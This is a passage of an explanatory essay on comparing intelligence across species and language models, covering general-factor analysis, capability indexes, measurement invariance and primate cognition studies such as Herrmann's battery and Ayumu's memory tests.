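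Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then tried an interactive test in 2011. People and a simple learning program moved around a small set of connected cells, looking for rewards that other characters left behind. The program did about as well as the people. It used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward to expect from each action in each situation.

Nearly everyone would rather conclude that something was wrong with the test than that people are no more intelligent than a table of running averages. The worlds in the test were small and unfamiliar, so most of what people know was no use in them. Legg and Hutter had suspected that roughly this might happen. The readiness to blame the test also shows that researchers trust tests of this kind when they rank minds in the order the researchers already believed in, which makes it hard for a test to correct that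 belief.

Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) argues for measuring animals, people and machines within one framework. It's a work of theory and review, and it doesn't rank species and machines. One of its main ideas is to arrange tasks by difficulty and see how a mind's success falls as the difficulty rises.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard build on this approach in *On the Measure of a Model* (2025). They want researchers to ask how generally a language model performs instead of whether it is intelligent. They point out that two systems can have the same average score even though one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at trivial ones. They measure generality as one divided by the spread of a system's successes along the scale of difficulty.

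This measure can give a lower score to a system that can do everything another can and more. If one system solves everything up to difficulty 5, another solves everything up to difficulty 10, and neither solves anything beyond its limit, the formula gives the first a generality of about 0.31 and the second about 0.11. Generality in this sense may be worth knowing, but it can't replace a measure of capability.

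*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, 2025) replaces the single score with 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of whoever answers it. The rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, areas of knowledge, and extraneous sources of difficulty such as length. Each runs from 0 to "5 or above". In one classic puzzle, the solver must work out that Sally will look for her marble in the basket where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. This puzzle may rate a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

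A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the team worked out the ability levels of 15 language models from the questions each one got right. If a system's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low. These profiles predicted success on individual questions better than rival methods, particularly on new kinds of task. Larger models had more knowledge, while models that reason step by step before answering were better at logic, mathematics and, to the team's surprise, understanding other minds. A follow-up, *Scales++* (2025), uses 16 of the dimensions to pick smaller sets of test questions.

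An IQ compares a person with a population, but levels on these scales don't depend on which other systems took the test, so the scales are better suited to minds very unlike ours. But they give each mind 18 numbers, which yield only a partial order unless someone weights the scales.

None of these projects placed an animal on its scale. The C-Test was given to people, the 2011 experiment tested people and a program, Legg and Veness tested programs, and Zhou and colleagues tested language models. Zhou's team drew partly on research into animal minds when choosing which abilities to test, but a chimpanzee can't read the questions. Someone would have to design wordless tasks that require the same abilities, then train the animal with food until it understood what to do. Legg and Hutter note that it's then hard to tell whether an animal failed to solve a task or failed to understand what the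 task was. Results also depend on which sense a task uses, since rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell.

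## Whether abilities rise and fall together

If a mind that was better than another at one ability was always better at all the others, any positive weighting of the abilities would put minds in the same order. Real abilities are less closely correlated than that. Psychologists have spent over a century measuring these correlations, first in people, then in other animals, and recently in language models.

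### Finding a general factor

Suppose we give three tests to a few hundred people and correlate the scores. A correlation of 1 means that scores on one test predict scores on the other exactly, and a correlation of 0 means that they give no help. These numbers are invented:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Puzzles | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

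We first rescale the three tests so that each has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. Then we find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of this total as possible.

One can find the weights by hand by giving each test a weight of 1 and adding up the rows, which gives 2.1 for vocabulary, 2.0 for arithmetic and 1.9 for puzzles. Vocabulary comes out highest because it correlates most with the other tests. The second round uses these sums as the weights. Vocabulary then gets 1 × 2.1 + 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.9, or 4.25, while arithmetic gets 4.02 and puzzles 3.75. After a few more rounds the weights settle into the proportions 1.06 to 1 to 0.93, and each further round doubles them.

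The sum with these weights is the first principal component. The multiplier of 2.0 is its eigenvalue, the amount of variance it accounts for. The total variance is 3, so the component accounts for 67% of it. Each test's correlation with the component is called its loading, and the loadings here are 0.87, 0.82 and 0.76.

A large share is easier to get with few tests. If n tests all correlate at r, the first component's share is

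(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n.

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 67% of the total variance with three tests and 55% with ten. With three unrelated tests, it still accounts for 33%. Factor analysis in the strict sense excludes the variance that each test shares with no other, so a factor that accounts for 75% of the shared variance may account for much less than 75% of the total.

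### One cause or many

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different tests correlate positively, and he proposed a single general intelligence to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews this history and reports that the first component of people's test scores usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. It also cites a study in which general factors from separately constructed sets of tests correlated above 0.95. Among people, then, the choice of a broad set of tests seems to matter little for measuring general intelligence.

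Spearman thought of the general factor as something like mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on many small processes and that any two tests happen to share some of them.

Suppose a mind has 100 independent processes, all equally important, and each test uses a random 50. Two tests will share about 25 processes, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The first principal component of ten such tests will explain about 55% of the variance, which is well within the usual human range. We could therefore find a general factor and rank people by it, even though nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to general intelligence.

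A general factor is also compatible with a mind made of specialised parts. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) argue in *General Intelligence in Another Primate* that some property of the whole brain could make all the parts work better or worse together, even if the parts do quite different jobs. The factor shows only that people who are good at one intellectual operation tend to be good at others, so it doesn't refute Howard Gardner's view that people have many separate ones.

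### Monkeys and apes

Deaner and colleagues (2006) compared 24 genera, or groups of closely related species, of primates on tasks ranging from tool use to memory. Genera that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at others. Later papers differ on how strong this pattern was. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, write that a general factor accounted for about 85% of the variance. Banerjee and colleagues write that it correctly predicted which of two genera would do better at a task in 85% of comparisons. That would be a less impressive result, since guessing gets half of these right. Banerjee and colleagues compare the 85% with a pairwise figure of their own, so their description is probably accurate.

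Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) compared 62 primate species on social learning, deception, tool use, innovation and getting at hidden food. One factor accounted for over 65% of the variance, and it correlated with the factor from Deaner's study. Amici and colleagues point out that separate skills could produce this result if the same conditions favoured all of them. For example, living in large groups might favour both social coordination and reasoning by analogy, so species that did so would evolve both.

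Averaging also strengthens correlations between abilities. One animal's success on one trial is partly luck, so it predicts success on another trial poorly. Luck mostly cancels out in an average over many animals and trials, so species averages can correlate strongly even when individual scores don't.

Banerjee and colleagues looked within a single species, giving 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. In one task, a monkey saw food go behind barrier A five times in a row and then behind barrier B, and had to resist reaching behind A again. Every task had a positive loading on a general factor, from 0.25 to 0.54. The square of a loading is the share of a task's variance that the factor accounts for, which averaged about 13% across the tasks. The factor predicted 64.5% of comparisons between pairs of monkeys. Only about 2% of simulations with random scores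 did better.

There was probably a general factor among the tamarins, but it was weak. Some of the tasks gave unreliable scores, which lowers correlations, and three of the four tasks with the lowest loadings, including grabbing a swinging raisin, barely tested thinking.

Amici and colleagues asked how much of primate ability is general and how much is specific to one kind of task. They note that one species often beats another at one task but loses to it at a different one, so some skills must be separate. They reanalysed results from 99 animals of seven species, including all four kinds of great ape, on 17 tasks. The tasks tested self-control, memory for hidden food, tracking food as cups changed places, and choosing which cloth or string would bring food closer.

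A species' overall level accounted for 17% of the variance, and its particular strengths in one kind of task accounted for another 17%. Individual animals differed little in overall level. Amici and colleagues conclude that primate minds are at least partly modular. But because the two shares are equal, their result is equally good evidence for general differences between species. Neither factor accounts for most of the variance, even when the two are combined, which isn't surprising when many tasks had three trials or fewer.

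Other results are mixed. According to Amici and colleagues, Schmitt and colleagues found that long-tailed macaques and olive baboons differed in particular kinds of task but not in overall level. Herrmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees in 15 areas and found that no single factor could account for the results. One factor covered spatial tasks, another covered two physical and two social areas, and the remaining areas fit neither. Amici and colleagues also warn that researchers can produce a general factor by choosing similar tasks. They say that supposedly diverse sets of tests for mice are nearly all spatial.

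Some skills come in a fairly clear order. Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues (2016), in *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality*, watched 36 primate species handle food in zoos and sorted their techniques into levels, from simple one-handed grips up to using both hands on different objects. Species that managed a higher level mostly managed all the lower ones too, and 86% of the species fitted this pattern exactly. If every species fitted it, any two would either tie or one would dominate the other, and we would have a total order without choosing any weights. Species at higher levels also tended to have larger brains and do better in cognitive tests. The observers scored people in the same way, in a university cafeteria in Zurich, and people scored well above the other primates. But this order covers only ways of handling food, and no similar order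 exists for mental abilities as a whole.

### The factor in language models

Researchers look for a general factor in machines by treating each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a standard set of questions for testing AI, as a test. Ilić and Gignac (2024) did this with 591 models and 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They called this factor achievement rather than intelligence because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems.

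Papers from 2026 found stronger factors in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that the first component accounted for 79% across 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each a model at one setting, such as a high or low level of reasoning. Krakauer found 90% with 19 models and only five benchmarks.

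These shares are well above the usual human ones, partly because the samples range from early language models to recent ones, so they don't show that machine intelligence is more unified than ours. Similarly, if we tested a class of children together with their teachers, the teachers would do better at everything, and the correlations would be higher than among the teachers alone.

Models' scores on different tests would probably correlate even if no single ability lay behind them. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age. Similarly, larger models that learn from more text get better at both history and programming, though knowing history doesn't help with programming. Most models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text and use the same basic network design, and companies tune their models with well-known benchmarks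 in mind.

Model size and improvement over time explain part of why abilities rise and fall together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 kinds of hard language and reasoning problem and found that one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, and when Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer instead removed the steady improvement over time, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the same kind of adjustment cut the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no fall.

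A substantial factor remains after each of these adjustments. They may also remove too much because, as Zhu notes, newer models really are more capable. If extra training improves everything at once, models do differ in a general way, and the factor roughly measures how much good training each has had. But it doesn't follow that any one ability produces the others, or that the pattern would survive a different kind of training. A chess program or AlphaGo would be far ahead on one test and very poor on the rest. Including enough such programs in the sample would make the correlations much lower.

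Counting altered copies of a model as separate minds also makes a result look more certain than it is, because the copies will have similar strengths and weaknesses. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, many of them altered copies of a few originals. It found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark explained the models' answers better than a general factor alone.

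The size of the factor even depends on the units of the scores. When Kearns stretched the scores near the top and bottom of the scale, the largest factor's share fell from 72% to 41%. A similar change raised the share to 92% in Zhu's data. Neither change affects which model did better on any test, so the order of the scores alone doesn't determine how dominant the general factor is.

### What fell in "The Rise and Fall of G"

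Across all 19 language models in Krakauer's paper, the first component's share of the variance stays at about 90%, so the general factor isn't fading. The decline that the paper's title suggests appears when Krakauer divides the models by release date. On the same five benchmarks, the share is 92% for seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% for seven released between April and September 2024.

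Krakauer attributes the fall to companies beginning to specialise. In the earlier period they all built larger versions of much the same model, but later they tried new designs and training methods, so their models came to differ in kind as well as in level. Krakauer argues that general progress can't explain the fall, because scores hardly have time to rise within a six-month period. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months, and scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition maths problems, were rising by about 34 percentage points a year, so the earlier group had much more time to spread out.

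A smaller spread in the models' overall level could produce the whole fall. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part with a variance of 9 and a part specific to the test with a variance of 1. The tests then correlate at 0.9, and by the formula above the first component of five tests accounts for 92% of the variance. If the variance of the general part drops to 2.5 and nothing else changes, the correlation drops to 0.71 and the first component's share to 77%. The models in this example became more alike in overall level but no more specialised, as we might expect when several companies are close competitors and some of the benchmarks are nearly too easy.

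Krakauer also gives a lower share of 64% for models released from September 2024 onwards. The figure comes from four models on four benchmarks, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor.

The evidence of trade-offs between skills is weaker than it looks. After subtracting the first component, Krakauer finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and concludes that models gain at some skills at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself forces most of these correlations to be negative. The five tests have nearly equal weights, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a positive remainder on one test must be offset by negative remainders on others. If five remainders add up to zero and have equal variances, their average correlation is −0.25 whatever the models are like.

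Competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, as does school arithmetic with writing short programs. These pairs may share skills that the other pairs don't, but with only 19 models this is tentative.

Several of the paper's numbers don't fit together:

- Krakauer reports 28 correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks have only 15 pairs. Eight have 28, and the abstract gives the number as eight.
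- The lowest correlation is 0.42 in the text and 0.04 in a chart. The two come from different sets of benchmarks. The 0.04 is between a programming test and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge.
- The average correlation among the five main benchmarks is supposed to be 0.82, which would give the first component about 86% of the variance. To reach 90%, the average would have to be about 0.88. Since 0.82 is also the average for the eight benchmarks, Krakauer may have carried it over by mistake.
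- For the four latest models, the second component has an eigenvalue of 1.88. The total is 4, and a first component with 64% leaves only 1.44.

The last error probably comes from dividing by the number of models in one step and by one less in another, which would inflate the eigenvalues by a third when there are four models. Correcting for this reduces 1.88 to 1.41. None of these errors overturns the finding that the correlations are positive. However, a correlation of 0.04 is barely above zero, and in the set of six benchmarks that includes it, the first component explains about 62% of the variance. Krakauer's 90% therefore depends a lot on which five benchmarks are in the set.

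### What one number fails to predict

Zhu tests how well the general factor predicts scores on a benchmark that was not used to estimate it. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools. In one of them, GDPval, judges compare models' work on professional tasks, and another tests whether a model can follow a bank's procedures. Zhu leaves out one of these four at a time and predicts each model's score on it from the other eleven.

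A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. So models' performance on this work differs in ways that their overall level doesn't capture, but only slightly.

The advantage appears with methods that add up weighted scores, which fitted best, but reverses with methods that build decision trees. Three factors also improved predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks, so the missing information isn't specific to paid work. Zhu also ran a standard test of how many factors the data support, and the result was one. But that test counts only factors that stand out from random noise, and with 96 configurations it can miss a small but useful one.

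For most purposes, a single score is a good summary of how current language models differ. A company that wants a model for banking should still look at the banking test, since a few percentage points may matter to it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Averaging over benchmarks is hard in practice because models seldom have scores on all the same ones. Old models have no scores on new benchmarks, and new models get nearly everything right on old ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index to get round this. The method comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), who put 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks, according to Zhu.

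The index treats a benchmark much as Elo's system treats an opponent. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A computer then looks for the values of C, D and s that bring the predictions as close as possible to all the known scores.

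In an invented example, two models have capabilities of 130 and 150, and three benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. On a benchmark of difficulty 100, the models should score 95% and 99%, which hardly separates them. At difficulty 140 they should score 27% and 73%, and at difficulty 160, 5% and 27%. If the weaker model took only the easiest benchmark and the stronger one only the hardest, we could still compare them, as long as we had used results from other models that took both to work out the two difficulties.

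As with chess ratings, the zero is arbitrary but the differences are meaningful. With a slope of 0.1, each step of 10 points multiplies the odds of a right answer by e, or about 2.7. But this equal spacing depends on the assumed curve, and another curve that fitted the scores about as well could space the models differently.

The index captures only differences in models' overall level. Suppose one model scores 80% on a programming benchmark and 40% on a science benchmark of the same difficulty and slope, while another scores 40% and 80%. The index rates both models as equally capable and predicts about 60% for all four scores, so each prediction is off by about 20 percentage points. Because the formula assumes a single dimension, a neat ranking is no evidence that one dimension is enough.

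It also leaves out whatever the benchmarks don't test. A model could get much better at handling objects or at learning a job over several months, and its position wouldn't change if no benchmark covered those skills.

### From one population to another

Even a very strong general factor describes only how members of one population differ from each other. It doesn't show that members of another population can be ranked on the same dimension.

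Imagine a test of words and a test of shapes. Suppose each person scores at their general level on both, while each language model scores 20 points above its general level on words and 20 points below it on shapes.

| Mind | General level | Words | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Person B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model A | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Model B | 60 | 80 | 40 |

Among the people, the two tests correlate perfectly and a single factor accounts for all the variation in scores. The same is true among the models, with the same factor loadings. But Model A scores 10 points higher than Person B on words and 30 points lower on shapes. The correlations within each group can't show this. A correlation is calculated from each score's distance from its group's average, so an advantage that every model shares raises the models' average without changing the correlation.

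Comparing the groups requires a test with what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that members of different groups who have the same level of ability can expect the same score. An arithmetic test in English lacks it if some test-takers read only Spanish, because they will score lower than English speakers who are equally good at arithmetic. The test may still rank the Spanish speakers against each other quite well, since those who are better at arithmetic will work out more of the questions from the numbers alone.

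Results from Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that tests often don't measure an ability equally in people and language models. They gave ten models several versions of Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes. People get about 81% right when the patterns are pictures. When the researchers turned the patterns into strings of letters and symbols, nine volunteers got about 43% right on multiple-choice questions, and GPT-5 got 54% on the same questions. The models generally did better on the text version than on the pictures, while people did worse. If both versions test the same ability, as the researchers argue, at least one of them doesn't test it equally in people and models.

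A search task showed a similar difference. Participants had to find tokens hidden in boxes without needlessly rechecking a box. People scored 90% from memory and 98% when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, yet some of them scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's score on one version rose from 63% to 99% when the picture came with a written description that added no new information. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people in which versions they found hard. The human samples had at most eleven people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the differences in what people and models found hard are large.

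Raven's matrices also relate differently to other abilities in people and in models. Psychologists treat the test as a standard measure of people's ability to solve new problems, and a person's score helps predict how well they will do on other tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues found that the models' scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with their average scores on other benchmarks, too weakly to predict much.

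Invariance is a problem for comparisons with apes as well. If a child beats a chimpanzee at a task in which a human experimenter points to the food, the child may be better at reasoning or may just be more used to people pointing. Finding a general factor among children can't show which explanation is right, because all the children are used to people pointing.

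## How far apart humans and great apes are

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the difference in mind between people and the higher animals, great as it is, is "one of degree and not of kind". If he was right, a chimpanzee has roughly our abilities in smaller amounts, and it makes sense to ask how much smaller.

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagree in their 2008 paper *Darwin's Mistake*. They accept that many animals notice relations they can see. Baboons, for example, can learn to tell a screen of identical pictures from a screen of assorted ones. But they find this much harder when there are only a few pictures, which suggests that they respond to the amount of variety and have no concept of sameness. Penn and his colleagues argue that only humans reason about relations that don't depend on how things look, such as opening, which relates a key to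 a lock and a tin opener to a tin.

If they are right, we can still rank a person above a chimpanzee at any task that needs this kind of reasoning. It is harder to say how far above, because the chimpanzee would score zero and we can't express the person's score as a multiple of that. The two views may also be compatible. A difference of degree between two brains might produce a difference of kind in what they can do, just as a small change in temperature turns ice into water.

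### Sixteen tasks for children and apes

The best-known attempt to compare people and apes on the same tests is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007). The study tested two explanations of human abilities. If people have more general intelligence than apes, children should do better at everything. But very young children should beat apes only at social tasks, and not yet at physical ones, if people have evolved a special talent for learning from each other.

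They tested 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 children from a German city. The children were two and a half years old and had been talking for about a year. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old and averaged 10, while the orangutans averaged 6. All of them did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. In most tasks, a human experimenter sat behind a table, and the child or ape chose a cup by putting a finger through a hole.

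The scores are percentages of correct responses:

| Task | What the child or ape had to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory | Remember where rewards are | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Object permanence | Follow a reward moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Rotation | Follow a hidden reward as its tray turns | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Transposition | Follow a hidden reward as cups swap places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
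| Relative numbers | Pick the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Addition numbers | Pick the larger amount after a transfer | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Noise | Find the reward by its rattle | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Shape | Find the reward by the bump it makes | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Tool use | Rake in a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tool properties | Choose the tool that will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Physical average** | | **68** | **68** | **59** |
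| Social learning | Copy a solution someone has shown | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Use a look, a point or a marker as a clue | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing cups | Show a person where the reward is | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Attentional state | Fit a gesture to where a person is looking | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Gaze following | Look where a person looks | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Intentions | See which cup a person is trying to reach | 85 | 59 | 56 |
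| **Social average** | | **74** | **36** | **33** |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues take this as strong evidence that small children have a special talent for learning what the people around them know. On their account, this talent is largely why human adults surpass apes at mathematics or engineering.

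They also mention the possibility that an understanding of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, sets people apart. The children did better at the noise, shape and tool-properties tasks, where one has to work out a cause before acting. This explanation would be closer to Penn's view.

Both averages, like any total score, are sensitive to how the tasks are weighted. Tool use had a single trial, which most of the children failed. Without it, the children lead on the physical tasks by about 73 to 67. Social learning had only three trials but counts for a third of the social average. Without it, the children's lead on the social tasks shrinks from 38 points to 20.

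The size of the gap also depends on how we treat guessing. The noise task used two cups, so guessing would be right half the time. Suppose that participants know the answer on a share k of the trials and guess on the rest. Their score is then k + (1 − k)/2. The children's 85% implies that they knew the answer 70% of the time, and the chimpanzees' 61% implies 22%. Correcting for guessing therefore doubles the gap from 24 points to 48. The order stays the same, but these numbers don't form an interval scale for minds.

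Neither group dominates the other, since the children did reliably better at nine tasks and the chimpanzees at three (transposition, addition and tool use). But toddlers are an odd choice for measuring the distance between species, because most of the apes were much closer to maturity. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) reports that a later study, which adapted the battery to follow development, found that children's skills develop faster than those of chimpanzees and bonobos. The gap is therefore probably smaller at age two and a half than at twenty.

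Testing adults would not settle the spacing of Yudkowsky's chart either, because the village idiot and Einstein would both presumably get nearly every answer right and so score almost the same, however different they are. Herrmann's team found no reliable difference between the species in how much individuals varied, which surprised them because apes are genetically much more varied than people. But the humans they tested were toddlers finding hidden rewards, so the result is little evidence about the human range.

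### Monkeys, lemurs and ravens take the test

Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. The monkeys did about as well as the apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques on the spatial tasks. They also beat both monkey species on the causal tasks, mostly because no monkey used the stick to rake in the food. On gaze following and intentions, which the battery groups as "theory of mind", the macaques averaged 59% and the chimpanzees 40%.

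*The lemur baseline* (Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler, 2020) tested three lemur species. One of them, the grey mouse lemur, has a brain of 1.6 cubic centimetres, while a chimpanzee's is about 368. The mouse lemurs picked the larger amount of food 66% of the time, the same rate as the chimpanzees. Ring-tailed lemurs scored 84% on the intentions task, against 59% for chimpanzees and 85% for children.

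It is hard to believe that a lemur understands intentions as well as a child and much better than a chimpanzee. In the task used to test this, a person keeps reaching for one of two cups, so an animal can succeed by choosing the cup nearest the moving hand. Fichtel and colleagues think the lemurs may have done this, though they find it puzzling that the apes didn't. Children might succeed in the same way or by understanding what the person wants, and they would get the same score either way, which is again the problem of measurement invariance.

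Pika's team raised eight ravens by hand and adapted the tasks for beaks. From the age of four months, the ravens performed much like chimpanzees and orangutans, except on spatial tasks. In another study, four species of parrot performed at chance, even though parrots have an equally good reputation for cleverness. Pika and colleagues suggest that upbringing may explain part of the difference, since the people who tested the ravens had also raised them, unlike those who tested the parrots.

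Many of these tasks may be too coarse to tell animal minds apart. This is a likelier explanation for the similar results than that animal minds are more alike than their brains suggest. Some fish and insects can also compare small quantities. An animal choosing between two cups can guess and be rewarded half the time, so it has little reason to concentrate. Fichtel and colleagues describe an experiment in which marmosets and squirrel monkeys did better at a memory task when the number of options rose from two to nine, apparently because careless guessing was rewarded less often.

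The social-learning task, by contrast, is too hard. None of the lemurs or macaques solved it, and only one baboon did, once. The animals had to learn from a human, and the solutions involved shaking a tube or inserting a stick, which is difficult without dexterous hands. Macaques and lemurs do learn from their own kind, so their scores of zero are weak evidence of how well they could copy a better-suited demonstration.

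If the battery barely separates a chimpanzee from a lemur, the children's tie with the chimpanzees on physical tasks is weak evidence that the two have similar minds. The children's lead on social tasks is more informative because it is large and appears in five of the six tasks. However, a person ran every test, which may have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no sign that it matters whether an ape deals with a person or another ape, and that their apes were bolder than the children. They also note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Since people have bred dogs to live with them, this could mean that dogs evolved real social skills, or that the tasks reward familiarity with human gestures.

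The data may not support the division into physical and social tasks either. Pika and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the data on children and chimpanzees that found no such split, only a separate factor for spatial tasks.

### A chimpanzee with a good memory

In 2007 a young chimpanzee appeared to beat people at a memory task. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa taught three chimpanzee mothers and their offspring to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in order. They then flashed five numerals at scattered positions and covered them with white squares, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order from memory. Random touching would succeed once in 120 attempts.

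Ayumu, the best of the young chimpanzees, competed against his mother Ai and nine university students. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students did about equally well. As the time fell to 430 and then 210 milliseconds, which is too short to move one's eyes around the screen, the students and Ai got steadily worse, but Ayumu did not. At 210 milliseconds he was correct about 79% of the time, far more often than any of the students.

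Ayumu's result is not a clean counterexample to human dominance over chimpanzees, because trained humans have matched him. He had practised similar tasks for many sessions, while the students had not practised at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) trained two people to match Ayumu's accuracy. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students who substantially outperformed him.

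So with practice, a chimpanzee can do about as well as practised people at a memory task that most people find extremely hard, but the evidence doesn't show that chimpanzees have better memories than humans. The comparison may overstate chimpanzees' ability, since Ayumu was the best of a handful of chimpanzees and his mother scored below the students. Other work also finds that the two species have similar working memory. According to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, the best chimpanzees in a search task could remember at least four boxes they had already opened, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

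If short-term memory differs so little, it probably can't explain much of the gap in what the two species achieve. A small difference could still matter if some kinds of reasoning need a minimum amount of memory, but nobody has shown where that minimum is.

### Changing one's mind and pretending

Some newer experiments test abilities that people once thought only humans had. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, studied what chimpanzees do when evidence conflicts. According to ScienceAlert, an experimenter hid a piece of apple in a box, and the chimpanzees received clues before choosing a box. Seeing the apple through a clear panel was strong evidence, while hearing a rattle or seeing crumbs was weak.

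The chimpanzees kept their first choice when the evidence against it was weaker than the evidence for it, and switched when it was stronger. This fitted a formal model of rational belief revision. Schleihauf and colleagues go further and conclude that the chimpanzees reflected on the evidence and weighed it. If so, both people and chimpanzees can weigh evidence, but they differ in how well they do it and in what they can weigh.

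The evidence that great apes can pretend comes from a single bonobo, Kanzi, who grew up among people and learned to communicate with printed symbols. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (2026), Bastos and Krupenye had a person pretend to pour juice and then asked Kanzi where the juice was. He usually answered correctly. To check that he didn't think the pretend juice was real, they let him choose between it and real juice, and he chose the real juice 77.8% of the time, according to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*. When they repeated the first test with an imaginary grape, he correctly identified its location in 68.9% of trials.

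A specialist in animal minds told Science Media Centre Spain that this was among the clearest evidence so far that another species can imagine things that aren't there. Povinelli, one of Darwin's critics from 2008, was not convinced, and told Scientific American that Kanzi might only have noticed which cup the researcher hadn't touched. Kanzi died in March 2025 aged 44, so nobody can now run the test on him that would decide between these explanations. The researchers hope to test other apes, including some without his unusual upbringing, according to Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026).

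Results like these have weakened several proposed differences of kind, but they do much less to narrow the gap in performance. A chimpanzee that revises its beliefs about a piece of apple still performs far below a jury or a laboratory, and testing only whether an ability exists doesn't measure that gap.

### Brain size and neurons

Brain volume is one measure of the design distance between species. A human brain has a volume of roughly 1,350 cubic centimetres, about 3.7 times a chimpanzee's 368. A chimpanzee's brain is 5.8 times as large as a long-tailed macaque's, which is 64 cubic centimetres. By this ratio, chimpanzees are further from macaques than humans are from chimpanzees, even though humans are the only one of the three species that builds boats.

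Scott Alexander claims that human brain volumes vary by about as much as the smallest of them exceeds a chimpanzee's. The standard deviation of human brain volume is about 10%, or 135 cubic centimetres. If volumes follow a bell curve, about 99% of adults have brains between 1,000 and 1,700 cubic centimetres. That range of 700 is close to the gap of about 630 between 1,000 and the chimpanzee's 368, so Alexander is right about the volumes. As a ratio, however, the gap to the chimpanzee is larger. The smallest of these human brains is 2.7 times the size of the chimpanzee's, while the largest is 1.7 times the size of the smallest.

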